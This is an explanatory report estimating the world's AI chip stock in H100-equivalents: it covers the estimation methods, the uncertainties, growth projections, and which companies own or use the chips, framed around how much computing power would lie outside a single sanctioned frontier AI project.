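# How much of the world's AI computing power would lie outside a single sanctioned frontier project, and who holds it

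## What is being counted, and outside of what?

A single sanctioned frontier project is an arrangement under which governments permit only one project to develop the most advanced AI. It might merge one country's laboratories or join the efforts of many states, and it might run on a few data centers or on most of the world's. Everyone else would have to stop short of the frontier. In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated, in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, that the world's stock of specialized AI chips was equivalent to more than 15 million Nvidia H100s, a data center chip launched in 2022. Any of these chips that the project did not use would stay with cloud companies, governments, universities and smaller firms. Gaming cards in private homes, which are not included in that total, would also lie outside the project.

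### Accelerators, gaming cards and mining machines

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor designed to do the arithmetic that AI models require. Most of that arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which multiplies numbers from two large grids and adds up the products. One product seldom depends on another, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units can compute thousands of them at once, while an ordinary processor computes only a few at a time. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* reports that Google's first accelerator, the TPU, ran neural networks with 29 times the throughput and 80 times the energy efficiency of an ordinary processor. It takes these figures from a 2018 lecture by the computer scientists John Hennessy and David Patterson.

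Nvidia's accelerators descend from graphics chips, which draw a picture by doing the same small calculation for millions of points at once, so a gaming card can also run or even train an AI model. Gaming cards mainly fall short in memory and connections. The most expensive part of an AI chip is its high-bandwidth memory, a fast type that sits in the same package as the processor, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). The H100 has 80 gigabytes of it, while gaming cards usually have 8 to 32 gigabytes of ordinary graphics memory, and recent models have no fast direct link between cards. Gaming cards are also far cheaper than the H100, whose release price was about $34,000, and they sit in bedrooms and offices, where an inspector would have a hard time finding them.

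Cryptocurrency miners repeat a calculation for a chance to earn new coins. Of the machines they have used, only graphics cards belong in a count of AI computing power. Bitcoin miners use chips that can compute only one fixed function, which makes the chips useless for AI. Ethereum miners mostly used graphics cards until the currency stopped needing miners in September 2022, and those cards can still do AI work.

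### FLOP/s and the H100-equivalent

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip can do in a second. Dividing the number of FLOP a job requires by a machine's FLOP/s gives the time the job takes.

A chip runs faster when it uses less precise numbers. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that halving the number of bits, or binary digits, used to store each number roughly doubles the speed. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about 1,980 trillion on 8-bit numbers. AI developers now commonly use 8-bit numbers, both to train models and to run finished ones, which is called inference.

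The H100-equivalent, or H100e, is a unit for adding up the computing power of different chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7, for instance, is rated at about 4,600 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and the H100 at 1,980 trillion. Each TPUv7 therefore counts as about 2.3 H100e, and a data center with 10,000 H100s and 10,000 TPUv7s has about 33,000 H100e.

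It seldom matters whether chips are compared at 16 bits or at 8, as long as both are measured at the same precision. Dividing the TPU's 8-bit speed by the H100's 16-bit speed gives 4.6, twice the correct figure. The mistake is easy to make because manufacturers tend to advertise speed at the lowest precision their chips support. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists Nvidia's B200, a successor to the H100, at 9,000 trillion operations a second, but that is at 4 bits. At 8 bits the speed is about 4,500 trillion, or 2.3 H100e.

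Epoch AI itself calls the H100e an imperfect proxy because it is based on paper specifications. Epoch AI also counts chips from delivery, although some can't be used until a building and power supply are ready.

The H100e measure's most obvious omission is memory. Nvidia's H200 has the same processor as the H100, as the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, points out, but it has 141 gigabytes of faster memory where the H100 has 80. The two chips have the same rated speed, so each counts as one H100e, yet the H200 is clearly better at inference. To write an answer, a chatbot must reread many of the model's stored numbers for each word or fragment of a word, and the processor does no arithmetic while it waits for memory. Training usually keeps the arithmetic units busier, which is why Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training.

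The links between chips matter too, because the largest models are split across several chips that must constantly exchange results. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, set out an index that accounts for both memory and links. *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) gives some of its results. Nvidia's GB300 has 2.5 times the H100's 8-bit speed but about 25 times its capacity for agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks in many steps. Nearly the same chip does about 1.9 times as much of this work when Nvidia links 72 of them together as when it links eight. These figures come from a model of one kind of workload that suits the newest hardware particularly well, so the factor of 25 does not carry over to AI work in general. Even so, the difference between 8-bit speed and inference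 capacity is too large to ignore. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) found that the 8-bit computing power of the world's chips grew only 2.6-fold while their inference capacity grew 4.6-fold.

The effect of software is harder to quantify. Engineers tune a model to the chip it runs on, and Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* guide warns customers not to expect a model trained on one kind of chip to perform well on another right away. A project that took over Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips would not immediately get the full computing power implied by their combined H100e, and neither would outsiders who pooled whatever chips they could find.

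Measuring the hardware outside a project in H100e overstates how well old accelerators and scattered gaming cards would run a large model, and understates how well a cloud company's new racks would. An H100e count is a fair first estimate of how much training outsiders could do, but a poor estimate of how many AI agents they could run.

### Why the remaining hardware limits the time

A monopoly is attractive mainly because it gives the project time. With no rival close behind, the project could study one system for a year before building the next. It would lose this advantage once somebody outside could build something comparable.

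Little has been published on how long a single project could hold its lead, but there are estimates for pauses, which raise the same problem. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the US guessed that if the United States stopped alone, it might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China stopped together but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next contender would likely take a couple of years to catch up. The researchers mention a joint global project only as a rival idea. They want nobody to build superintelligence (AI far smarter than people at every mental task) until it is safe. Their agreement would still have to deal with the same chips as a monopoly would.

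A rough calculation shows how much the number of chips matters. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Real training runs fall well short of a chip's rated speed, so this calculation assumes half of it. Sixteen H100s would then need about eight years, a thousand would need seven weeks, and ten thousand would need less than five days. These times are optimistic for outsiders because they assume that the chips are in one place with fast links between them, and that the operators are skilled. But the calculation also holds the amount of computation fixed, while in practice better algorithms and data reduce the computation needed to train an equally capable model each year. An outsider who never bought another chip would therefore still get closer to any fixed level of ability. For this reason, Scher and colleagues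 would restrict some AI research as well as hardware.

However, chips outside the project do not shorten the time anyone needs to reach the frontier if they are used only to answer customers' questions under inspection.

### Three meanings of "outside"

"Outside the project" can mean that the project does not use a chip, that nobody monitors what the chip does, or that the authorities do not know where it is. The outside stock, meaning all the chips the project does not use, is by far the largest group. It includes the unmonitored chips, which in turn include the unlocated ones, also called undeclared compute.

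For example, an H100 in a cloud company's large data center might run an existing chatbot for a bank. The company has reported the data center as a registered cluster, which is a group of chips large enough that its owner must report it and accept monitoring. Inspectors can confirm that the chip is doing inference and not training anything new. The chip counts as part of the outside stock only because the project does not have the use of it.

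If the cloud company then sells the chip, along with seven others, to an engineering firm, the chip becomes unmonitored. The sale is on record and the firm's address is correct, but eight H100s fall below the reporting threshold and nobody checks what they do. If the firm then sells the chip for cash to a buyer who gives a false name, it becomes unlocated as well. The hardware is the same after both sales, so the chip still counts as one H100e.

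The size threshold determines how much hardware may legally go unmonitored. Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100e, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, together outside monitored facilities. Their agreement would also ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²² FLOP. Sixteen unmonitored H100s running at half their rated speed could reach the approval threshold in about a week, but would need two years to reach the ban threshold. Combining many such groups over ordinary networks, known as distributed training, would shorten these times.

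Monitoring also depends on the consent of whoever controls the territory. If a state expelled the inspectors, all the registered clusters there would immediately become unmonitored, though their locations would still be known. Chips that no one can find are a different problem, because they can't be inspected, seized or disabled. An estimate of the outside stock that combines these cases will make a monopoly look either hopeless or easy, depending on which case the reader has in mind.

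### Owner, user and host country

The question of who holds the chips also has more than one answer. Suppose an American cloud company buys 10,000 accelerators, installs them in Malaysia and rents them to an AI developer in France. A table of chips by owner would list them under the cloud company, a table by user would list them under the French developer, and customs records would show them arriving in Malaysia. Adding up the three sources would count the 10,000 chips as 30,000.

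The companies that use AI chips often don't own them. Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, runs its models on over a million of Amazon's Trainium chips, according to Peake, and rents TPUs from Google. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) therefore counts the computing power that developers use separately from the computing power they own. Measuring where the chips are located requires a third count. Epoch AI's *AI chips* overview, which draws on customs records and domestic production figures, reports that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States by October 2026, and about 10% in China.

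Each party also controls something different. The user decides what runs on the chips, the owner can end the lease, and the host government can send in the police or cut the power. If a sanctioned project absorbed the French developer in the example, it would gain the firm's staff and models, but it would have the 10,000 chips only as long as the American company kept renting them out. If inspectors wanted to see the chips, they would have to ask the Malaysian government.

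## How many AI chips exist?

Customers had bought AI chips totaling roughly 50 million H100e by early December 2026. This figure is an extrapolation, and anything from 40 to 60 million would fit the evidence. It is based on chip makers' sales, which avoids double counting because a maker sells each chip only once. The latest worldwide total based on reported sales is Epoch AI's estimate of about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025.

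Older, lower figures still circulate. Epoch AI announced its first total, more than 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e), on January 8, 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. By May the figure was 20 million, in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Most of the increase came from one more quarter of sales, the last of 2025, when Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei shipped about 4.5 million H100e, based on numbers in Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. By the end of 2026, the 15 million figure will probably be too low by a factor of three.

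### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Chip makers rarely publish how many chips they sell, but Nvidia, which supplies more than 60% of the world's AI computing power according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), publishes its revenue every quarter. Epoch AI splits this revenue between chip models, divides each model's share by its average price to get the number of chips, and multiplies that by the model's H100e value.

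Nvidia reports "compute" revenue separately from revenue for the cables and switches that connect chips. Compute revenue was about $11 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023, $39 billion the next year, $102 billion the year after that, and $111 billion in the nine months to October 2025. Epoch AI subtracts the few percent that comes from software and cloud services.

The split between models comes mostly from what Nvidia's executives tell investors. They said, for example, that Blackwell, the generation after the H100, brought in $11 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2025. The split matters because a dollar buys very different amounts of computing power depending on the chip. The H20, for instance, is a slowed-down chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules on China. Analysts quoted by Reuters thought Nvidia sold about a million of them in 2024 for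 over $12 billion. Each does about 300 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so a million of them equal only 150,000 H100e. If Epoch AI had mistaken that revenue for H100 sales at $28,000 each, it would have counted almost 430,000.

The Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, is a good worked example because Nvidia has since disclosed enough to test the answer. Hopper chips earned roughly 80% of Nvidia's compute revenue in 2023 and 2024, and a smaller share as Blackwell took over in 2025. Their quarterly revenue adds up to about $126 billion through October 2025. At an average price of $30,000, that is 4.2 million chips, or 4.2 million H100e, since each chip counts as one H100e.

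The price is the weakest part of this estimate. CNBC reported in March 2024 that analysts put the H100 at $25,000 to $40,000, while the Financial Times cited a SemiAnalysis estimate of $20,000 to $23,000 that September. Dividing by $25,000 instead of $30,000 raises the count to 5 million chips. Some of the revenue also came from complete servers, which include processors, memory and casing as well as AI chips. Epoch AI set its price ranges high enough to allow for these parts rather than subtracting them one by one.

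In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips for $100 billion, excluding China. Epoch AI's full model gives 4.3 million chips, which is close to Huang's count, although its revenue estimate does not match his. Epoch AI kept its price nearer to $30,000 because a lower price would have implied about 5 million chips, which Huang would be unlikely to round down to 4 million.

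Epoch AI's model matches Huang's count less closely for Blackwell. His slide showed 6 million Blackwell chips, but he counted the two pieces of silicon in each package separately, so the usual count is 3 million. The model gives 2.54 million, about 15% fewer. In the racks Nvidia mostly sells them in, each Blackwell chip has about 2.5 times the H100's 8-bit speed, so Huang's count implies 7.5 million H100e, against 6.4 million in the model. Epoch AI may have set the Blackwell price too high or credited some Blackwell revenue to Hopper. Either error would make the total slightly too low.

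Epoch AI gives each uncertain input a range, such as a price of $25,000 to $32,000 for a Hopper chip sold in 2024. A computer picks a random value from each range, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many times. The median result is the estimate, and the central 90% of results form the confidence interval. Most of these intervals run from about two thirds of the estimate to one and a half times it. The procedure shows how uncertain inputs combine, but it can't correct a range that was wrong to begin with.

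### Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese makers

The evidence is patchier for chipmakers other than Nvidia. The table gives each maker's shipments in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi, and the evidence Epoch AI uses for its estimate.

| Maker | Shipments, Q4 2025 (H100e) | Where Epoch AI's estimate starts |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | Nvidia's own compute revenue |
| Google | 976,000 | Revenue of its supplier, Broadcom |
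| AMD | 226,000 | Data center revenue, which also covers ordinary processors |
| Amazon | 221,000 | One public statement of the number of chips |
| Huawei | 132,000 | Outside analysts' counts |

Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished chips. Broadcom reported $12.2 billion of AI chip revenue for 2024 and said custom accelerators made up about two thirds of it. Meta, the other main buyer of these accelerators, disclosed spending nearly $1 billion, which leaves roughly $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google. The same reasoning gives around $12 billion for Google in 2025.

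Nobody publishes a price for a TPU, so Epoch AI estimates one by adding Broadcom's profit to the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and assembly. It assumes a profit margin of about 60% of the selling price, so a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. Its estimate for the v7, the newest TPU in the 2025 count, is about $12,000. One research firm estimated $8,000, and at that price the same spending would have bought 50% more chips. Epoch AI also has to guess how many of each version Google bought, based largely on conversations with people who know the industry.

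These guesses have a large effect on the total because TPUs are cheap for their speed. A billion dollars buys about 190,000 H100e of v7 TPUs at $12,000 each, but only about 36,000 H100s at $28,000 each. Google pays a supplier's price, while Nvidia's customers also pay for Nvidia's profits. Each billion dollars that Epoch AI adds to or removes from its estimate of Google's TPU spending therefore changes the world total about five times as much as a billion spent on H100s.

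Epoch AI is least confident in its figures for Amazon, with reason. In early January 2026 it estimated from satellite images, company statements and analysts' reports that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. It counted the chips at two data centers that Amazon runs for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi, and then guessed what share of all Trainium2 chips were there. A month later Amazon announced that 1.4 million had "landed". Epoch AI's estimate was 1.8 times that number, a bigger error than most of its intervals allow for. It now uses Amazon's number, or about 930,000 H100e. The correction lowered the world total by about 700,000 H100e, roughly 5% of the January figure.

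Epoch AI's count may be too low. It leaves out Trainium3 for lack of evidence about volumes, though Amazon made the chip generally available in December 2025. Estimates of the number of older Amazon chips range from 200,000 to a million, but each has only about 30% of a Trainium2's speed.

AMD reports revenue from its AI chips and its ordinary server processors as a single figure. It said its AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024 but gave no figure for 2025. Epoch AI had to assume that their share of data center revenue in 2025 fell as low as 25% in the second quarter and recovered to as much as 53% in the third. Prices range from about $10,000 for an older model sold in bulk to $30,000 for the newest. The estimate of AMD's chip count is therefore imprecise, but AMD accounts for 5% of shipments, so this has little effect on the total.

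For Huawei, Epoch AI combines other analysts' counts, which disagree. SemiAnalysis expected the company to ship about 650,000 of its better chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2025, while the brokerage Bernstein expected 350,000. The US Commerce Department put all Ascend production at 200,000, possibly because it counted only chips made wholly inside China. Epoch AI sided with SemiAnalysis, whose work it considers much more detailed. The resulting estimate for Huawei in 2025 is about 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. The interval is narrower than the disagreement between the analysts, so it probably understates the uncertainty.

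Cambricon, a smaller Chinese maker that Epoch AI has since added, reports selling 117,436 chips in 2025 in its annual report. About 7,000 were small, cheap chips for use outside data centers, which leaves about 110,000 accelerators. Each has roughly a quarter of an H100's computing power, so Cambricon's sales for the year add less than 30,000 H100e, about as much as Nvidia ships in a day.

### How far off the total could be

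About 12 million of the estimated 20 million come from Nvidia, and that figure could be off by 15%, judging by the gap between Epoch AI's Blackwell count and Huang's. The other 8 million could be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. If the two errors are unrelated, the true total is probably between 17 and 24 million.

A few other figures support this. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) counts 3.4 million rack-mounted Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's supply. At 2.5 H100e each, that implies a world total of about 21 million H100e. The same organization produced both numbers, so this is more a consistency check than an outside opinion. Huang's disclosure is the closest thing to an outside opinion. It gives 4 million Hoppers and 3 million Blackwells by October 2025, or 11.5 million H100e, excluding China and other chipmakers.

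Electric power offers a rougher check. Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that the chips in its first total would draw over 10 gigawatts, around twice the average consumption of New York City. It multiplied the number of each chip by that chip's maximum sustained draw, so the result can't confirm the chip count. But it implies a ratio of about 0.7 kilowatts per H100e, which can be tested against other evidence. Epoch AI estimates that servers, networks and cooling bring a data center's total draw to about twice that of its chips, or about 1.3 kilowatts per H100e.

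OpenAI is the only leading AI developer to have disclosed the power capacity of its computing fleet over several years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 into about 1.7 million H100e, or 1.1 kilowatts each. OpenAI's fleet is newer than the world average and should use less power for the same work, so the two ratios agree fairly well. At these ratios, the 16 million H100e that Epoch AI thought were running at that time would draw 17 to 21 gigawatts. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page put the worldwide draw at tens of gigawatts, comparable to that of New York state.

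This check would catch a count that was off by a factor of three, but not one that was off by a third. The ratio of power to H100e also needs updating each time the check is repeated, because it has been falling. OpenAI's fleet needed about 1.9 kilowatts per H100e in 2023 and 1.6 in 2024. The same power use that indicated one million H100e in 2023 would indicate almost two million at the end of 2025.

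### What the count leaves out

Many of the 20 million chips were not yet running at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million were, assuming a delay of one quarter between sale and use. With a delay of two quarters, about 12 million would have been running. This matters for a sanctioned project because uninstalled chips do no computing but are easier to move than installed ones. They also draw no power, so an estimate based on electricity use would miss them, while one based on sales would include them.

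Epoch AI does not subtract chips that have broken down or been switched off. It expects an AI chip to last three to six years, so some of the earliest in its data have probably gone, but these make up little of the total so far. Nvidia's entire compute revenue in the year to January 2023 would have bought fewer than a million A100s, the H100's predecessor, at $12,000 each. An A100 is worth about 0.3 H100e, so scrapping all of them would cut the total by about 300,000 H100e, or 1.5%. For the same reason, chips from before the data begin, in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the others, would add little to the total.

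Chips from makers that Epoch AI does not track probably account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed hundreds of thousands of its own chips, but most are probably early models much slower than an H100. Intel hoped to sell 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3 chips in 2025, each roughly equal to an H100 on paper, and then wrote off $361 million of unsold Gaudi stock. Microsoft has its own chip, and startups such as Cerebras sell theirs. Together, all of these might add a million or two H100e to the 2025 total.

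Epoch AI's total excludes gaming cards. It considers the omission minor because Nvidia has earned close to 90% of its revenue from data centers in recent years. But revenue is a poor guide to how much gaming cards would add, since they are cheap and people keep them for years. The total does include smuggled accelerators, because Epoch AI counts each sale wherever the chip ends up.

### Growth, and the stock in late 2026

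Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's stock of AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% range of 2.7-fold to 4.1-fold.

More recent work suggests that growth has slowed. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* measures the computing power that makers sell each quarter instead of the total that exists. Quarterly sales grew about 2.5-fold a year from 2024 on, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023, when the success of ChatGPT set off a rush for H100s. The 3.3-fold average includes that rush, so it is probably too high to project forward. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year for long enough, the stock will grow at the same rate, which fits Li's measurement of 2.6-fold growth over the latest year.

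Epoch AI found some evidence that sales slowed further in 2026, but the change was not statistically significant. Any slowdown may also be a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of Rubin, Blackwell's successor, in the quarter that ended in July 2026. By contrast, *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs, worth 2 million H100e, in its third fiscal quarter of 2026. That is about twice what Google received in the last quarter of 2025.

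The projected stock at the end of 2026 depends on which of these rates is used. The next table starts from 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 and quarterly sales of 4.5 million. Every figure in it is an extrapolation.

| What happens in 2026 | H100e sold by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Quarterly sales stay at the late-2025 level | 38 million |
| The stock grows 2.6-fold | 52 million |
| Quarterly sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year | 53 million |
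| The stock grows 3.3-fold | 66 million |

The TPU figure makes the lowest row unlikely, since Google's purchases alone had doubled by the summer. The highest row would require a return to the pace of earlier years, and I found no sign of that. The middle rows imply that customers had bought about 50 million H100e by early December. If chips take a quarter to come online, about 40 million of those would be running.

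If the world's AI computing power grows 2.6-fold in a year, buyers will have acquired about 60% of the total within that year. An agreement that gave a sanctioned project every new chip could therefore give it most of the world's AI computing power after a year, without taking any chips already sold. If negotiators took a year longer to reach that agreement, about 2.6 times as much computing power would already be in other hands.

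### The AI 2027 forecast against the record

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario for the arrival of superhuman AI. Its compute forecast put the world's stock of AI chips at about 10 million H100e in March 2025 and projected 100 million by December 2027. Epoch AI's later figures imply a stock of about 9 million in March 2025, close to the forecast's starting estimate.

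The stock must grow about 2.2-fold a year to get from 20 million at the end of 2025 to 100 million two years later. It has so far grown faster than that. If quarterly sales keep rising 2.5-fold a year, the stock will pass 100 million around the end of August 2027 and reach about 135 million by December. If sales grow at that pace until the end of 2026 and then level off, the stock will still reach about 98 million in December 2027.

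The forecast looked bold in 2025 but now looks slightly cautious, though a parts shortage could still make it accurate or too high. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, identify high-bandwidth memory as the bottleneck in chip production, and they estimate future output from projected memory shipments through 2027 instead of extending past sales. They add that delays in building data centers could postpone the use of chips already produced. Such delays would increase the number of chips in storage without changing the number sold.

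## Which companies own the data center chips, and who uses them?

Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. These five American companies are called hyperscalers because they run the largest data centers. An earlier version of Epoch AI's calculation showed their share rising from about 60% to about two thirds, so the increase is more certain than the exact percentages.

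The ownership estimates stop at the fourth quarter of 2025 because the figures for early 2026 were still provisional. If customers have now bought about 50 million H100e, the estimates cover only the first 40% of that computing power. The newer chips may have gone to a somewhat different mix of buyers.

### Holdings at the end of 2025

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google is the largest owner by a wide margin, with about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world total. About 3.7 million of that is Google's own TPUs, and the rest is Nvidia chips. Meta owns about 2.3 million H100e, with 1.8 million from Nvidia and the rest from AMD.

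Since 71% of 20 million is 14.2 million, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle must have owned about 6.9 million between them. The table splits this total in proportion to each company's estimated purchases from Nvidia and AMD, plus Amazon's own Trainium chips. The ranges are Epoch AI's 90% intervals.

| Owner | H100e, end of 2025 | Range or basis |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 million | 4.3 to 5.9 million |
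| Microsoft | about 3.4 million | Share of the 6.9 million |
| Amazon | about 2.4 million | Share of the 6.9 million |
| Meta | 2.3 million | 1.9 to 2.8 million |
| Oracle | about 1.1 million | Share of the 6.9 million |
| CoreWeave | 850,000 | 810,000 to 870,000 |
| xAI | 550,000 | Capacity of its two main data centers |

Meta's figure could be off by about a fifth in either direction. The figures for Microsoft and Amazon are probably no more accurate, and Oracle's is less accurate. CoreWeave is the largest of the neoclouds, smaller companies that mainly rent out AI chips. xAI is Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX. The table and the world total leave out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves.

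The hyperscalers' share may not have kept rising in 2026. In the quarter that ended in January 2026, Nvidia earned slightly over half of its data center revenue from the five hyperscalers and said other customers led the growth. Earlier in 2025, about half had come from the big cloud companies, even without counting Meta.

Google is also no longer the only owner of TPUs. Anthropic ordered $21 billion worth of the v7 model in late 2025 and early 2026, and Broadcom's chief executive spoke of supplying it with 1 gigawatt of them during 2026. Epoch AI converts that to about 600,000 chips, or roughly 1.4 million H100e, more than CoreWeave owned at the end of 2025. Some of the TPUs that Broadcom shipped this summer may therefore belong to Anthropic. In late October, *AI: Google's TPU Moment* (Parekh, 2026) reported that OpenAI also planned to buy TPUs and that Oracle would rent them out.

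### How analysts infer who bought the chips

Nvidia does not publish how many chips each company buys. Its filings give the revenue shares of its largest direct customers but don't name them, and many of those customers are server makers that resell the chips in finished machines. So Epoch AI starts from what Nvidia's executives tell investors about groups of customers. For the quarter ending in January 2025, for example, they said that "large cloud service providers" brought in about half of data center revenue. Epoch AI takes this phrase to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and "hyperscalers" to mean those four plus Meta. Nvidia confirmed the second reading a year later, when it referred to its top five customers.

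Bloomberg's analysts estimated in January 2025 that Microsoft accounted for 19% of Nvidia's total revenue, Meta for 9.3%, Amazon for 7.5% and Google for 5.6%. Data centers brought in about 88% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, and hyperscalers have little reason to buy the gaming cards included in the rest, so Microsoft's share of data center sales was about 21%. The research firm Omdia counted chips and found a similar ranking for 2024, with 485,000 for Microsoft, 224,000 for Meta, 196,000 for Amazon, 169,000 for Google and 125,000 for Oracle.

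Capital spending figures help check estimates of chip ownership, mainly for Microsoft and Meta, which get most of their AI chips from Nvidia. If Meta's share of Nvidia's data center sales had stayed at the 11% that analysts estimated for 2024, Nvidia would have received a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending in 2025, during an AI building boom. Epoch AI found this implausible and raised the estimate to about 13%. This check is of little use for Amazon, which also builds warehouses, or for Google, which spends heavily on data centers full of TPUs.

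Epoch AI makes two more adjustments to convert a share of revenue into a share of chips. It excludes the H20 and Nvidia's other China models from the chips it divides among American hyperscalers, because they have no use for those models. It also accounts for hyperscalers paying 5 to 10% less than smaller buyers, which gets them 3 to 6% more chips per dollar than the market average.

More direct evidence exists for a few owners. CoreWeave told investors that it had 53,000 chips and 70 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, and 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts a year later. The increase works out to about 1,470 watts per added chip. An H100 with its share of the server and network draws almost exactly that much, so nearly all the new chips must have been H100s or H200s. In 2025 CoreWeave disclosed only its power capacity, which reached 850 megawatts. Epoch AI calculates that CoreWeave was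 running about 500,000 chips at the end of 2025, equivalent to 780,000 H100e, and had more waiting for power. The calculation uses CoreWeave's power capacity, the roughly 2,100 to 2,300 watts that each newer chip needs, and Nvidia's sales, which show roughly how many of each kind were on the market.

The result is consistent with CoreWeave's accounts. Such a fleet would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025 if four fifths of its hours had been rented at market rates. CoreWeave's actual revenue was $5.1 billion.

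Epoch AI checks its estimate of Oracle's chip purchases against one site, the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle runs for OpenAI. Oracle's estimated share of Nvidia's sales implies that it bought just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters of 2025. By September, it had about 250,000 H100e in Abilene. It is plausible that half of Oracle's purchases went to its largest project, but an estimate of 400,000 or 700,000 would also have passed this check.

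The method is weakest where it depends on one analyst, Omdia. Only Omdia has published a figure for Oracle's purchases in 2024 or estimated who bought AMD's main AI chip that year (about half to Meta and 30% to Microsoft). Epoch AI applies the AMD split to 2025 as well and allows Meta's share to be anywhere from 30 to 60%. Omdia's counts also look low. Meta said in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 chips of the H100 generation that year, about 50% more than Omdia counted, though Omdia may have counted only part of the year.

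The estimates for Amazon and Google are also uncertain. Epoch AI assigns each about 9% of Nvidia's data center sales in 2025, partly because it has no recent evidence to separate them. It also has to apply the 2024 shares to 2023, although few chips from that year are still important.

Epoch AI treats a company as the owner of the chips it seems to control, even when outside investors hold a stake, as they do in one of xAI's two data centers. Its count for a company may also include chips that are still at a server assembler.

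### The sixth that nobody has itemized

About 17% of the world's AI computing power, or 3.3 million H100e, belongs to owners other than the hyperscalers, CoreWeave, xAI and the Chinese companies. The Chinese companies own just over 5%. Nearly all of the 17% is Nvidia hardware, and it amounts to about a quarter of Nvidia's sales. Epoch AI groups it under "Other" and does not attempt a full breakdown. The buyers are numerous, and many are private companies with no duty to report. They often buy through server makers.

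"Other" is what remains after subtracting everyone else's share, so errors in those shares change its size. If the hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's sales were five percentage points lower than estimated, "Other" would grow by about 650,000 H100e, or a fifth. It probably also includes chips smuggled to China, since most of them seem to have passed through server assemblers or small Asian clouds.

Neoclouds may own most of the remainder. Besides CoreWeave, the best known are Lambda, Nebius, Nscale and Crusoe, and there are dozens more. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. If that holds for computing power, those 15 own less than 850,000 H100e, and at least 2.4 million belong to others. These would be smaller clouds, clouds in Asia and the Middle East, and companies that keep their own servers.

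About 15% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025 came from what it calls sovereign AI, meaning projects that governments outside the United States promote to build up national computing power. At Nvidia's usual mix of chips, that would be more than a million H100e for the year. Nvidia names Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom as the main locations. Companies own most of these projects, so a French or Canadian company can be counted under both neoclouds and sovereign AI, and adding the two categories would count its chips twice.

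Tesla is the clearest example of a company that buys chips for its own use. It told investors that it had 120,000 H100e for training at the end of September 2025, mostly to develop self-driving software. Other firms run their own servers for control or data privacy, and research laboratories own large clusters that do conventional scientific computing alongside AI.

There is little public information about which clusters hold Nvidia's chips. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) lists the Nvidia clusters that its researchers could find in company announcements, filings and trade reporting up to July 1, 2026. It includes about 461,000 working chips of the H100's generation, or about one in nine of the 4 million that Nvidia had sold outside China. Nearly half of the 461,000 are in a single xAI data center.

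The smaller owners in the index have far fewer chips. Voltage Park, an American neocloud, has 24,000 H100-generation chips. Deutsche Telekom has 10,000 Blackwells in Munich, SoftBank in Japan and Naver in South Korea have 4,000 each, and E2E Networks in India has about 1,000. The French AI developer Mistral has 13,800 of the newest Blackwells, or about 35,000 H100e. The "Other" category is almost a hundred times the size of Mistral's cluster.

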